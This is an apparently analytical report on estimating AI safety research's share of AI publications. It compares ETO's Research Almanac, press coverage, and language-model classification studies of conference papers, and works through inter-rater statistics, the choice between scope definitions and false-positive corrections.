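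The estimate assumes that ETO calculates the country percentages from all articles, including those with no recorded affiliation. It probably does, because the ten countries listed for safety add up to only 57%, even though an article by authors from two countries counts for both. If ETO instead leaves out articles without an affiliation, both totals are too low, but the share would change only if safety articles lack affiliations more or less often than other AI articles.

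The rise from 2% to 3% exaggerates the change. Dividing 30,000 by 1.2 million gives 2.5%, which ETO reported as 2%. Both inputs are rounded, so the exact figure may have been slightly below 2.5%, and the increase since then is probably closer to 0.6 percentage points than to 1.

Safety's share in the second edition is harder to determine. The 45,000 safety articles would round to 2% only if there were more than 1.8 million AI articles, 50% more than in the first edition. That is possible, but it would mean the number of AI articles barely grew between the second and third editions. Safety's share may already have been closer to 3% than to 2%.

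### Why fast growth left the share so low

The number of safety articles grew by a factor of 4.15 between 2017 and 2022, while ETO reports that AI research as a whole grew by a factor of 2.21. Safety's share of AI research therefore nearly doubled, growing by a factor of about 1.9 (4.15 / 2.21), which is hard to reconcile with the impression that the share was flat.

The published 2% is an average over six years, so it doesn't show how safety's share changed. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024), a news article on the first edition, puts the yearly count of safety articles at around 1,800 at the start of the period and over 7,000 at the end. If AI research grew by the same number of articles each year, it went from about 125,000 articles in 2017 to 275,000 in 2022, and safety's share rose from roughly 1.4% to 2.7%.

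Consecutive editions also share five of their six years, so the average changes slowly even if the latest year is unusual. Rounding to a whole percent hides most of the remaining change.

Geography holds the world figure down as well. This table uses the ETO data for 2019–2024, and the last column is arithmetic:

| Authors from | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles | Safety's share of the country's AI articles |
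|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 35% | 4.5% |
| China | 365% | 119% | 1.5% |
| India | 1,481% | 212% | 1.2% |

Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all three countries. But total AI research grew fastest in China and India, where safety's share is lowest, and the world average falls as these two countries account for more of the total. Safety's share can therefore rise quickly within each country but slowly worldwide.

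Safety has a larger share of citations than of articles. In the first edition, ETO found that the average safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. Safety articles therefore received between 4% and 5% of all citations to AI research. Citation counts favour fields with a few famous papers, so they are a poor measure of how much work people are doing.

### The falling American share

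American authors contributed to 40% of the safety articles in the first edition of ETO's Research Almanac, 30% in the second and 21% in the third. Chinese authors contributed to 12% in each edition.

It would be easy to conclude that American researchers were abandoning safety. The counts don't support that. American output rose by 66% between 2019 and 2024, and the totals behind the percentages behave oddly:

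- 40% of 30,000 is 12,000 American articles in 2017–2022.
- 30% of 45,000 is 13,500 in 2018–2023.
- ETO lists 11,829 for 2019–2024.

The count fell by about 12% from the second period to the third. It should have risen, because the third period replaces 2018 with 2024 and American output was growing, so the underlying data must have changed.

ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new system, introduced in 2025, for matching authors to organisations and countries. The system added more than 3.5 million country affiliations, and ETO warned that corrections to country data had lowered some publication counts. ETO also removed Web of Science from the corpus, which reduced the number of publications by about 7%. It found that the loss was spread fairly evenly across regions and fields. A 7% cut would have reduced 13,500 American articles to about 12,600, so corrected affiliations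 or some other revision probably account for the rest of the drop.

The earlier fall from 40% to 30% also looks too large to result from the change of period alone. China's share stayed the same and Europe's fell from 19% to 18%, so the ten points went to other countries or to articles with no country. According to ETO's guide to the Almanac, articles without affiliations still count towards a field's total. If more such articles enter the corpus, every country's percentage can fall without any change in who does the research.

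Some of the American decline is presumably real, because safety research grew much faster in China and India over the latest period. Comparing editions can't show how much of the decline is real. Comparing figures within one edition is safer, since they all come from the same version of the data.

World totals also change between editions. The safety count rose from 30,000 to 45,000 when 2023 replaced 2017 in the period covered. For that replacement alone to explain the rise, 2023 would need nearly 17,000 articles, more than twice as many as 2022. ETO does report an especially big jump in 2023, but some of the increase probably came from older articles that were added to the corpus late or relabeled.

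### How the press used the figure

The 2% figure reached a wider audience in April 2024, when ETO gave the first edition to the news site Semafor as an exclusive. Semafor's article reported that ETO had chosen a broad definition, that deciding what counts takes judgement, and that companies do safety work they never publish. It did not mention the restriction to English or classifier error.

The article also reported that 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 were on safety, compared with 1% of Chinese ones. The Chinese figure covers only papers with an English title or abstract.

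The estimate uses a broad definition of AI safety, which makes the share larger, so someone who wanted a low number would be unlikely to choose it. A reader might suspect a motive for making the field look small because, as Semafor reported, CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, is a prominent advocate of AI safety.

Albergotti (2024), in *a new study finds little research on ai safety*, the newsletter version of the same story, dropped all of these qualifications. He called the disparity an indicator of "how inadequate safety research is today". The share can't support that on its own, since a boom in medical imaging papers would lower it even if nobody did any less safety work. In the full article, he noted that 30,000 papers "over five years" could also sound like a lot, given how new the technology is. (The period covers six years.)

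DailyAI shrank the figure further, giving it as both "a mere 2%" and "less than 2%", although ETO's own totals come to about 2.5%. DailyAI mentioned technology companies' unpublished work and speculated that Chinese research might be hard to examine, but it didn't mention that ETO had excluded articles published only in Chinese.

This is how the main caveats fared:

| | Broad definition | English only | Classifier error | Unpublished work |
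|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semafor's article | Kept | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Albergotti's newsletter | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| DailyAI | Partly kept | Lost | Lost | Kept |

In fairness to the journalists, ETO's 2024 post called its figures "estimates" without explaining why and referred readers to the documentation for details, though it did state the language restriction. The follow-up post put the warning about false positives near the top.

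The omitted caveats affect the 2% estimate in different ways. A narrower definition of safety would lower the share. Including articles published only in Chinese would also lower it, if they resemble the Chinese research that ETO can see. Classifier error could make the estimate either too high or too low.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives an unrelated estimate that about 2% of papers at top machine learning venues are relevant to safety. It appeared before ETO's first analysis and covers selected venues, not AI research as a whole, so neither figure confirms the other.

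### Whether the Almanac separates explainability

The Almanac has a page for AI safety and, since its latest update, one for adversarial machine learning, but none for explainability or interpretability. ETO's 2024 post mentions the topic only in a list of prominent groups of papers within safety research, which includes explainable machine learning, data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. The list gives no yearly counts.

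The distinction is also missing from the data behind the Almanac. ETO publishes its labels for the works in OpenAlex, an open database of research, and marks each AI article only as true or false for safety. A paper on circuits in neural networks and a paper on biased hiring software would get the same label if the classifier counted both as safety research.

Other researchers could use these labels to count interpretability papers by year. They could take every OpenAlex article that the classifier marked as safety and search the titles and abstracts for terms such as "explainable" or "mechanistic interpretability". The public dataset from CSET covers English-language works published after 2009, so the counts could go back to 2010. They would combine the errors of the classifier with those of a keyword search, and would miss any interpretability paper that the classifier had rejected as too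 far from real-world use.

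## Classifying conference papers with language models

A language model can label papers from written instructions, without the rules and hand-labelled examples that ETO's classifier needed. Roytburg and Miller, Silva, and the AI Safety Research Tracker have all used language models to find safety papers in the programmes of leading conferences.

### From abstract to label

The procedure is much the same in each case:

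1. The researchers write a prompt that defines each class and adds rules for borderline papers.
2. A program adds a paper's title and abstract to the prompt and sends it to the model.
3. The model returns a label in a fixed format, usually with a short explanation and sometimes a confidence score.
4. The program stores the answer and moves on to the next paper.

The model classifies papers using the definition of safety in the prompt, so changing the definition means editing the prompt and running the program again.

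A language model, unlike a keyword query, represents each word based on the words around it, so "alignment" affects the label differently in an abstract about CT scans than in one about human preferences. Silva gives this as the reason for using a model, and adds the example of "bias", which can be statistical or social.

Roytburg and Miller prompted the model to classify each paper by its core focus and gave examples. A method that makes language models less likely to produce harmful content counts as safety, but protection against traditional cybersecurity threats does not. The prompt also excludes datasets and surveys that make no new contribution to safety or ethics, which could remove some safety benchmarks.

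All three studies classify papers by title and abstract alone, so a label partly reflects how authors present their work. If two teams run similar experiments on a language model's internals, but one mentions overseeing advanced systems in its abstract and the other mentions efficiency, their papers could easily get different labels. The spread of fashionable terms can therefore inflate measured growth here too, though it should have less effect on a model that judges a paper's main focus than on a phrase search.

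The labels are also slightly random because Silva ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, which lets the output vary between runs. Some borderline papers might get a different label on a second run.

### The AI Safety Research Tracker

The Tracker has the simplest design of the three. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, its team ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, on all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. The model put each paper in one of four classes:

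- AI safety, meaning frontier systems and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and XAI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains, such as interpretability or scalable oversight (supervising systems on tasks that people struggle to check). It also scored each paper on a seven-point scale for how central safety is to it. The scoring came after the classification, so papers with low scores stayed in the count.

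| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew by a factor of 111 and their share by a factor of 25. Both figures depend heavily on the first year, which had only nine safety papers. Measured from 2020, the share grew by a factor of 12. The share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%.

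The 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML because NeurIPS meets at the end of the year. The total is still almost as high as in 2025 because these two conferences have grown by 70%, from 7,033 accepted papers in 2025 by Silva's count. Leaving out NeurIPS should affect the share less than the count, because the three conferences have had similar shares so far. If NeurIPS accepts as many papers as in 2025 and 8.3% of them are on safety, it will add about 440 to the 999 safety papers already counted.

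The post reports no precision, recall or comparison with human labels. The team revised the prompt until the classification seemed fair by its own criteria. It published the rubric, the code and the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can look up a doubtful case. But the reasoning is weak evidence that a label is right, because a language model can write a plausible justification for a wrong answer.

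Classification errors matter most in the early years. If the model wrongly flags one in every 1,000 papers that are not about safety, about three of the nine safety papers counted in 2019 would be errors, but only 11 of the 999 in 2026. True growth would then be faster than the table suggests. It would be slower if the model missed a larger share of safety papers in the early years, for instance because authors then described safety work in terms that the prompt does not cover.

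The team also considered scoring papers by their relevance to existential risk, but decided against it because language models judged this relevance poorly and even people could disagree about it.

### Keywords first, then a model

Roytburg and Miller wanted to know whether safety and ethics researchers work together, so they needed papers from both fields. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of each field, and two graduate researchers reviewed the lists. They gave every paper that matched at least one keyword to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, in batches of eight. For each paper, the model returned a yes or no, a confidence score and a reason.

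The filters reduced 102,329 papers to 6,442. The final share in this table covers safety and ethics together:

| Conferences | Papers collected | Left after keywords | Left after the model | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 6.7% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 5.7% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 | 406 | 5.1% |
| AAAI | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 | 5.5% |
| Language conferences | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 4.1% |
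| AIES, FAccT and SaTML | 1,603 | 1,518 | 1,461 | 91% |

(SaTML is a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The keyword column adds up to 11,746, slightly below the total of 11,831 that Roytburg and Miller give.)

The keywords matched 13% of papers at NeurIPS but only about 6% at ICLR and ICML, which publish similar research. The model then removed nearly half of the NeurIPS matches and almost none of those from ICLR. The final shares were fairly close, which is reassuring, but it is unclear why the keyword match rates differed so much. The model classified only the keyword matches, so it could not recover any relevant papers that the keywords had missed.

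Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated papers from NeurIPS. The safety keywords found 91% of the safety papers, and the ethics keywords found 80% of the ethics papers. These figures probably overstate recall in the wider literature, because the safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys as the keywords.

The keywords also had high false-positive rates, 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so Roytburg and Miller added the language model. These rates are hard to reconcile with the table. If the safety keywords matched 41% of unrelated NeurIPS papers, about that share of the conference's papers should have passed the filter, but only 13% did. The gap is too large to be chance in a sample of 75. Perhaps the test counted ethics papers with safety keywords as errors, or used looser matching than the final filter. If the matching was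 looser, the final filter's recall may be lower than 91%.

The study used a language model to select papers, then used keywords to assign each paper to a field. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords counted as pure ethics, and the rest counted as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers (2.8% of the corpus), 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Assigning fields by keyword brought back some of the problems of keyword counting. For example, "interpretability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a study of circuits that uses both words would count as mixed.

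On their main question, Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations were between authors from the same field.

### Silva's question about anti-Black harm

Silva measured the growth of safety research as part of a study of whether AI safety, as the field now defines it, addresses harm to Black people. The argument builds on the work of the Jamaican writer and theorist Sylvia Wynter, who holds that the modern Western idea of the human treats the white, bourgeois man as if he stood for everyone and casts Black people as his opposite. Silva argues that the usual definition of AI safety works in the same way, treating some harms as catastrophes and leaving others, including racial discrimination, to be handled as bias.

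Silva turned this argument into three expectations and specified in advance what would contradict each of them:

| Expectation | What would contradict it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Research on racial harm stays out of the conferences where safety research appears | It grows at machine learning and language conferences alongside safety | 139 of 254 race-focused papers appeared at three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of the corpus |
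| Safety research relies on measurements of models | It uses participants, deployed systems and audits about as often as ethics research does | Each appeared in about 1% of safety papers or fewer, compared with 5% to 10% of ethics papers |
| Researchers describe racial harm as bias | They describe it in safety terms | 3 of the 254 papers used safety terms |

The main finding is that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities in its abstract. Eight mentioned race at all, six of them only as a dataset attribute. Among ethics papers, 77 named Black communities. This count is a minimum because the model missed abstracts that referred to these communities only indirectly, for example as "dark-skinned patients".

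The definitions produce part of this result. Silva's rules put papers on social bias in language models in the ethics class unless they treat it mainly as a safety problem with frontier models. Silva acknowledges this and relies instead on three measures that are supposed to be independent of the class labels: how often safety papers mention race, where race-focused papers appear, and what vocabulary they use. The first is not really independent, because the rules already exclude most papers on racial bias from the safety class. The evidence from venues and vocabulary is stronger.

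Some of the best evidence comes from several papers that found that toxicity classifiers, detoxification methods or alignment training harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These measures are meant to make language models safer, but the researchers described the harm as an ethics problem.

It is less clear that Wynter's theory explains the pattern. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Silva sees this as support for the theory, since a field that claims to protect humanity rarely refers to actual people. But much safety research, such as work on circuits, studies a model without reference to particular users, so its authors may have had no community to name, which could also explain the low count.

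### Screening and confirming safety papers

To save money, Silva screened all 69,290 papers with a short prompt, then used a prompt of about 4,100 words to label only the papers that passed. This cost about 81% less than using the long prompt on every paper.

For the screen, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash put each paper in one of four classes similar to the Tracker's. Its instructions were to choose ethics or safety in unclear cases. The screen kept 8,374 papers (12.1% of the corpus), 3,172 as safety candidates and 5,202 as ethics candidates.

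The long prompt went to a variant of the same model. It included worked examples of difficult cases, such as unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. The model scored how central the safety or ethics concern was to each paper:

- 1 for a side note
- 2 for a goal as important as the paper's other goals
- 3 for the primary goal

Papers that scored 1 were excluded. This confirmation gate kept 2,182 safety papers (69% of the candidates) and 4,226 ethics papers (81%). The model could record that a different class would fit a paper better, but the paper kept its original class.

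These are the confirmed safety papers by year. The figure for 2021 and 2022 is what remains after subtracting the other years from the total:

| | 2020 | 2021–2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 16,935 | 10,736 | 14,513 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 126 | 160 | 580 | 1,282 |
| Safety's share | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers grew by a factor of 38 and their share by a factor of 13, while the share of ethics papers rose only from about 5% to 6%. In 2025 there were more safety papers than ethics papers, 1,282 to 1,213, but slightly different labelling could reverse that lead of 69. The safety lead at the seven machine learning and language conferences, 1,255 to 836, is much more convincing.

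Silva also compared the confirmed papers with all the papers that passed the screen. In every year, the confirmed share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for both safety and ethics. Silva concludes that the lenient screen did not create the trend. This is correct for the rise in percentage points, which is about the same whether we count only the confirmed papers or all those that passed the screen.

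Adding 1.5 points to the confirmed safety shares gives about 2% in 2020 and 7.9% in 2025, which lowers the growth factor from 13 to 4. On these figures, the gate removed about three-quarters of the safety candidates in 2020 but only a fifth in 2025. Perhaps, as Silva suggests, safety papers became more focused on the topic as the field grew. Still, the gate's reliability is important because most of the difference between fourfold and thirteenfold growth depends on how strictly it filtered a small number of early papers.

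### Cohen's kappa

To check the labels, Silva ran a second language model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, on samples of the same papers with the same prompts. The simplest way to compare two sets of labels is to calculate how often they agree, but this can be misleading when one label is very common. For example, two people who each approve 90% of papers at random will agree on about 82% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement that the labellers reached beyond chance with the most they could have reached:

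kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On a commonly used scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", and higher values are "almost perfect".

For the confirmation gate, Silva reports 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.46. The study's own model passed about 77% of papers. These three figures imply that the second model passed about 91%, which gives the following table for 1,000 papers:

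| | Second model passes | Second model removes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study model passes | 765 | 5 | 770 |
| Study model removes | 145 | 85 | 230 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The calculation goes like this:

1. The models agree on 765 + 85 = 850 papers, so observed agreement is 0.85.
2. By chance, both would pass a paper with probability 0.77 × 0.91 = 0.70.
3. By chance, both would remove a paper with probability 0.23 × 0.09 = 0.02.
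4. Chance agreement is therefore 0.72.
5. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or 0.46.

The two models agreed on 85% of papers. Chance alone would produce 72% agreement because both models pass most papers, so their agreement was 13 points above chance, out of a possible 28.

Silva's main checks show how much kappa depends on the label:

| Label | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the screen keeps a paper | 98% | 0.89 |
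| Whether the gate confirms a paper | 85% | 0.46 |
| Whether the abstract mentions harm to people | 85% | 0.70 |
| Which group of subdomains a paper belongs to | 85% | 0.83 |

The same 85% agreement gives three very different kappas because chance agreement differs. About half of the confirmed abstracts mention harm to people, so chance agreement on that label is only about 50%. There are 14 groups of subdomains, seven for safety and seven for ethics, and two models choosing among them at random would agree about 12% of the time.

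The kappa of 0.83 is slightly too high, because both models were given the screen's decision on whether a paper was in the safety class or the ethics class. They could disagree only about the seven groups within that class. Allowing for this would reduce kappa to about 0.80, by a rough calculation from the group sizes. That is still good agreement, and it matters for interpretability, which makes up nearly all of its group.

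The screen's agreement score of 0.89 is impressive given that both models dropped about 88% of papers. They would have agreed on around 78% of papers by chance, and they agreed on most of the rest.

### Whether the gate is as weak as its kappa

A low kappa alongside high agreement is a known paradox, and statisticians disagree about how to deal with it. Silva therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, AC1 estimates it as 2p(1 − p), where p is the average proportion of papers that the models pass. In the reconstructed table, p is 0.84, chance agreement is 0.27 and AC1 is 0.79. This AC1 matches Silva's published figure, which suggests that the reconstruction is close to the real data.

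The gate looks reliable by AC1 but doubtful by kappa, and the table is more informative than either. The gate is meant to remove papers, but the second model would have removed only 85 of the 230 that the study model removed. It removed hardly any that the study model kept, so the two models seem to differ mainly in how strict they are. If the second model had run the gate, Silva would have confirmed about 7,600 safety and ethics papers instead of 6,408.

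One of the paper's authors reviewed the cases where the models disagreed and agreed with the study model in 29 of 34 gate decisions. This supports the stricter threshold, but the reviewer applied definitions from the study's own prompt, and another coder might choose a different threshold.

The study model did worse on the screen, where the author sided with it in only 12 of 30 disagreements. In the other 18, the screen had kept a paper that the author would have dropped, such as one on statistical bias. Silva had designed the screen to err toward keeping papers.

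Roytburg and Miller also report a kappa of 0.925, but this appears to be the plain agreement rate, mistakenly labelled as kappa. Two people checked 120 of the language model's decisions, from ACL 2025, NeurIPS 2024 and ICML 2022, and agreed with each other on 111, which is exactly 92.5%. If each person accepted about 54% of the papers, as the model did overall, chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa about 0.85.

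The model matched one person on 109 papers and the other on 113, so it agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other. This is the only one of the three studies that reports checking its language model's labels against human labels without first selecting disputed cases. However, the check covers only papers that had passed the keyword filter.

### Errors that both models make

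Agreement between two models does not prove that either is right, because they can make the same mistake. Both of Silva's models received the same prompt and abstracts. If the prompt describes a borderline case badly, or an abstract leaves out the safety motive, both models are likely to misclassify the paper in the same way. Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same text and may reproduce the same assumptions about what counts as safety.

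Neither kappa nor a review of disagreements can detect papers that both models misclassify in the same way, a limitation Silva states. These errors could matter a great deal because the screen dropped 60,916 papers. If 1% of those were safety papers, the study missed about 600, compared with the 2,182 it found.

Reading a random sample of the dropped papers could reveal such errors, but the sample would have to be large. Even if someone read 300 and found no safety papers, as many as 1% of the dropped papers could still be safety papers.

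## Why the estimates of safety's share differ

The studies search different corpora, define safety differently, make different labelling errors and cover different years. The gap between the 2% and 8.3% estimates disappears, and even reverses, when the years match.

### Matching the years

The 2% that ETO published is an average over 2018 to 2023. The 6.4% from Silva is for 2025 alone, and the Tracker's 8.3% is for 2026 alone. Adding up the yearly counts gives shares for nearly the same period:

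| | Period | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2019–2024 | about 3.1% |
| Tracker | 2019–2024 | 1.9% |
| Silva | 2020–2024 | 1.8% |

The earlier estimate of 3.1%, from the country tables of the Emerging Technology Observatory, is now the highest of the three. The same goes for 2022 alone, when safety made up roughly 2.7% of the articles in the Almanac and 1.0% of the papers in the Tracker. The headline figures make safety look four times as common at leading conferences mostly because they compare 2021 with 2026.

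The two conference studies agree closely when compared year by year. Both give 1.5% for 2023, and they differ by 0.2 percentage points in 2024 and 0.3 in 2025. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the studies use similar definitions and related language models, and about 60% of the papers in Silva's study come from the Tracker's three conferences.

### What a broad database adds

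ETO's corpus lowers its estimate of safety's share over the same years. The share might otherwise be higher still, because ETO's definition of safety is much wider than the other two.

Safety's share of a database is the average of its shares in different kinds of research, weighted by the number of papers of each kind. Suppose a tenth of the articles in a database are the kind that machine learning conferences publish, and the rest apply AI in other fields. Under a wide definition, safety makes up 10% of the conference-style work and 2% of the applied work. Its share of the whole database is then 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. A study of only the conferences would find a higher share, 5%, even with a narrower definition that excluded half of those safety papers.

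The Tracker's three conferences accepted 31,566 papers between 2019 and 2024, which is 1.7% of the roughly 1.84 million AI articles in ETO's Almanac. Even if a tenth of those conference papers counted as safety under ETO's rules, they would make up less than 6% of its 56,000 safety articles. The two kinds of study therefore measure largely separate bodies of research.

Applied articles rarely qualify as safety research because ETO requires safety to be an article's main subject. An article that uses a standard neural network to find tumours is mainly about finding tumours, even though patients depend on the network being reliable. ETO also considers an article less likely to qualify if it stresses performance gains on benchmarks.

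Medicine is a large block of applied work, but most of the dilution of safety's share must come from other fields. Removing the nearly 200,000 medical articles that ETO counts from the total would raise the share only from 3.1% to 3.4%, even if none of them were on safety.

Silva's data allow a rough estimate of safety's share at conferences under ETO's definition. ETO counts research on unwanted bias as safety, while Silva puts it in the ethics class, where fairness makes up about 40% of papers. Adding those fairness papers to Silva's safety papers raises the share for 2020 to 2024 from 1.8% to about 4.3%. Excluding three ethics conferences lowers it to about 3.4%, if fairness makes up the same part of ethics research elsewhere. Both figures are too low, because they leave out robustness and explainability for narrow models, which ETO also includes. Under similar definitions, safety's share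 is therefore probably higher at the conferences than in the database.

### Scope rules side by side

A scope rule determines which class a borderline paper belongs to. The table compares four studies' scope rules for six topics. Hallucinations are false statements that a language model presents as fact, and jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. An asterisk marks an entry inferred from a study's general wording because the study gives no explicit rule.

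| Topic | ETO | Roytburg and Miller | Silva | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Safety | Safety | Reliability, or ethics if aimed at affected people | Reliability |
| Robustness of narrow models, such as image classifiers | Safety | Safety | Reliability | Unclear |
| Fairness and social bias | Safety, if about unwanted bias in systems or data | Ethics | Ethics, unless mainly a frontier-safety problem | Ethics |
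| Privacy | Mostly excluded | Ethics | Ethics, but extracting data from language models is safety | Unclear |
| Hallucination | Safety* | Safety* | Reliability* | Reliability |
| Jailbreaks | Safety* | Safety | Safety | Safety* |

Jailbreaks are the only topic that all four estimates treat the same way. It is unclear how the Tracker classifies robustness, because it has a class for reliability outside safety but also a safety subdomain called adversarial robustness. That subdomain was the Tracker's largest from 2020 to 2022, before chatbots were widely used, so it may include papers on attacks against image classifiers that Silva would exclude.

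Roytburg and Miller's rules are broader than their description of the field. In their abstract, they say that safety centres on scaled intelligence, deceptive behaviour and existential risk. But their prompt defines safety as the technical work of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and well behaved, and their safety keywords include "testing", "validation" and "black-box models".

One of Silva's rules could inflate the measured growth of safety research. It counts work on adversarial robustness as reliability if the model is a narrow vision system, but as safety if the model is a large language model or an agent. A researcher who published attacks on image classifiers in 2020 and on chatbots in 2025 would appear to have moved into safety, although the work is much the same. ETO's rules count both papers as safety, which may partly explain why its share was higher than the conference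 shares in 2022, before most of the move to language models. None of the studies measures how much of the growth comes from researchers switching to a different kind of model.

### The matched-paper test

The best evidence on scope comes from comparing two sets of labels for the same papers. Silva took the 5,446 papers that Roytburg and Miller had selected from conferences in both corpora, and matched them by title within each conference and year. This worked for 4,317 papers, or 79%. The table shows where Silva's first-pass screen had put them:

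| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability and XAI | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two studies largely agree about ethics but disagree about nearly three-quarters of the papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled as safety, even though the screen was lenient. Silva's confirmation gate later removed about a third of all safety candidates, so the final labels probably agree even less.

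The disagreement is concentrated at the conferences that publish most of the technical work. Silva's screen classified 96.6% of the matched papers from FAccT, an ethics conference, as ethics or safety, compared with 37.3% of those from NeurIPS.

Silva attributes the pattern to differing definitions. Roytburg and Miller follow a broad agenda that includes robustness, uncertainty, verification and all explainability. Silva counts these topics as reliability, which explains the 31.0%, but adding the reliability class to safety would raise agreement to only 58%.

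The 32.1% in general machine learning is harder to interpret. According to Silva, these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in reinforcement learning that explores conservatively. If Roytburg and Miller meant to include such work, this is another difference of scope. But they told their model to exclude papers with only a loose connection to safety, so some of these papers may have been misclassified, either by their model or by Silva's. Finding out which explanation applies would require reading the papers.

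Roytburg and Miller classified 2,226 of the matched papers as safety, including explainability. Using narrower rules, Silva's screen classified about 680 of the same papers as safety, about 70% fewer. Roytburg and Miller had classified roughly 100 of those 680 as ethics.

Silva's overall share is higher, despite a narrower definition of safety, because the screen found a great many papers that Roytburg and Miller did not select. The screen labelled 4.6% of its whole corpus as safety, while Roytburg and Miller's safety papers make up 2.8% of theirs, or 3.4% with the papers they called mixed.

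This group contains an estimated 1,600 papers, about half of the 3,172 safety candidates that the screen found. About 680 of the candidates are in the matched set, leaving nearly 2,500. The 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, which Roytburg and Miller did not have, would account for about 700 of those, and failed title matches might account for another 200.

The screen probably misclassified some of these papers. Many others must have failed to match Roytburg and Miller's keywords or been excluded by their rule against most datasets and surveys. The test could show which papers Silva's rules remove from another study's list, but not which papers that study had missed, because it covered only papers the study had already selected.

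### The case for each definition

The field's history supports the broad definition. Roytburg and Miller give a central place in their account of the field to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. Two of its five problems are robustness to distributional shift and safe exploration in reinforcement learning. A rule that classifies both topics as reliability or general machine learning excludes them from safety, at least for narrow systems.

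Another reason to prefer a broad definition of safety is that it covers harm from present-day systems. A self-driving car that fails to recognise a pedestrian can kill someone whether or not anyone ever builds a highly capable general system. ETO also wanted its measure to be useful to people with a wide range of views about what safety means. It warns readers with narrower concerns that its figures may cover different research from what they have in mind.

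The argument for the narrow definition is that nearly any improvement to a model makes it more reliable in some way, so if all such improvements count as safety, the count of safety papers grows whenever ordinary research does. Silva cites work by Ren and colleagues on "safetywashing", the presentation of general progress in capability as progress in safety. Counting reliability separately guards against this.

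Silva's other reason is that the narrow definition matches the risks that trigger action in AI companies' own safety frameworks, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva adopts this definition to criticise it. But Silva notes that NVIDIA's framework covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and that Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use. The definition is also narrower than that of the *International AI Safety Report*, which includes malfunctions and systemic risks.

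The narrow definition seems better for judging how much work addresses the risks of advanced AI, because a broad count could double without any new papers on those risks. But it is a poor guide to how much researchers do to make today's systems dependable. Silva plans to release labels for all four classes, which would let readers choose a definition and add reliability back in if they want.

### False positives when a topic is rare

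Labelling errors would remain even if everyone agreed on a corpus and a definition. Calculating their effect requires one more term. Specificity is the fraction of off-topic papers that a method correctly leaves out, so one minus specificity is the false-positive rate. The measured share has two parts, the safety papers that the method finds and the other papers that it wrongly flags:

measured share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

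For the earlier example, with a true share of 2%, a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, this gives a measured share of 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.58%, and about 38% of the labels are wrong. With a true share of 20%, the same method would give a measured share of 16.8%, and fewer than 5% of the labels would be wrong.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the error rates are known, the equation can be solved for the true share. Write p for the true share, m for the measured share, r for recall and s for specificity:

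1. m = pr + (1 − p)(1 − s)
2. m = pr + (1 − s) − p(1 − s)
3. m + s − 1 = p(r + s − 1)
4. p = (m + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

The last line is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, it gives (0.0258 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0158 / 0.79 = 2%, the true share.

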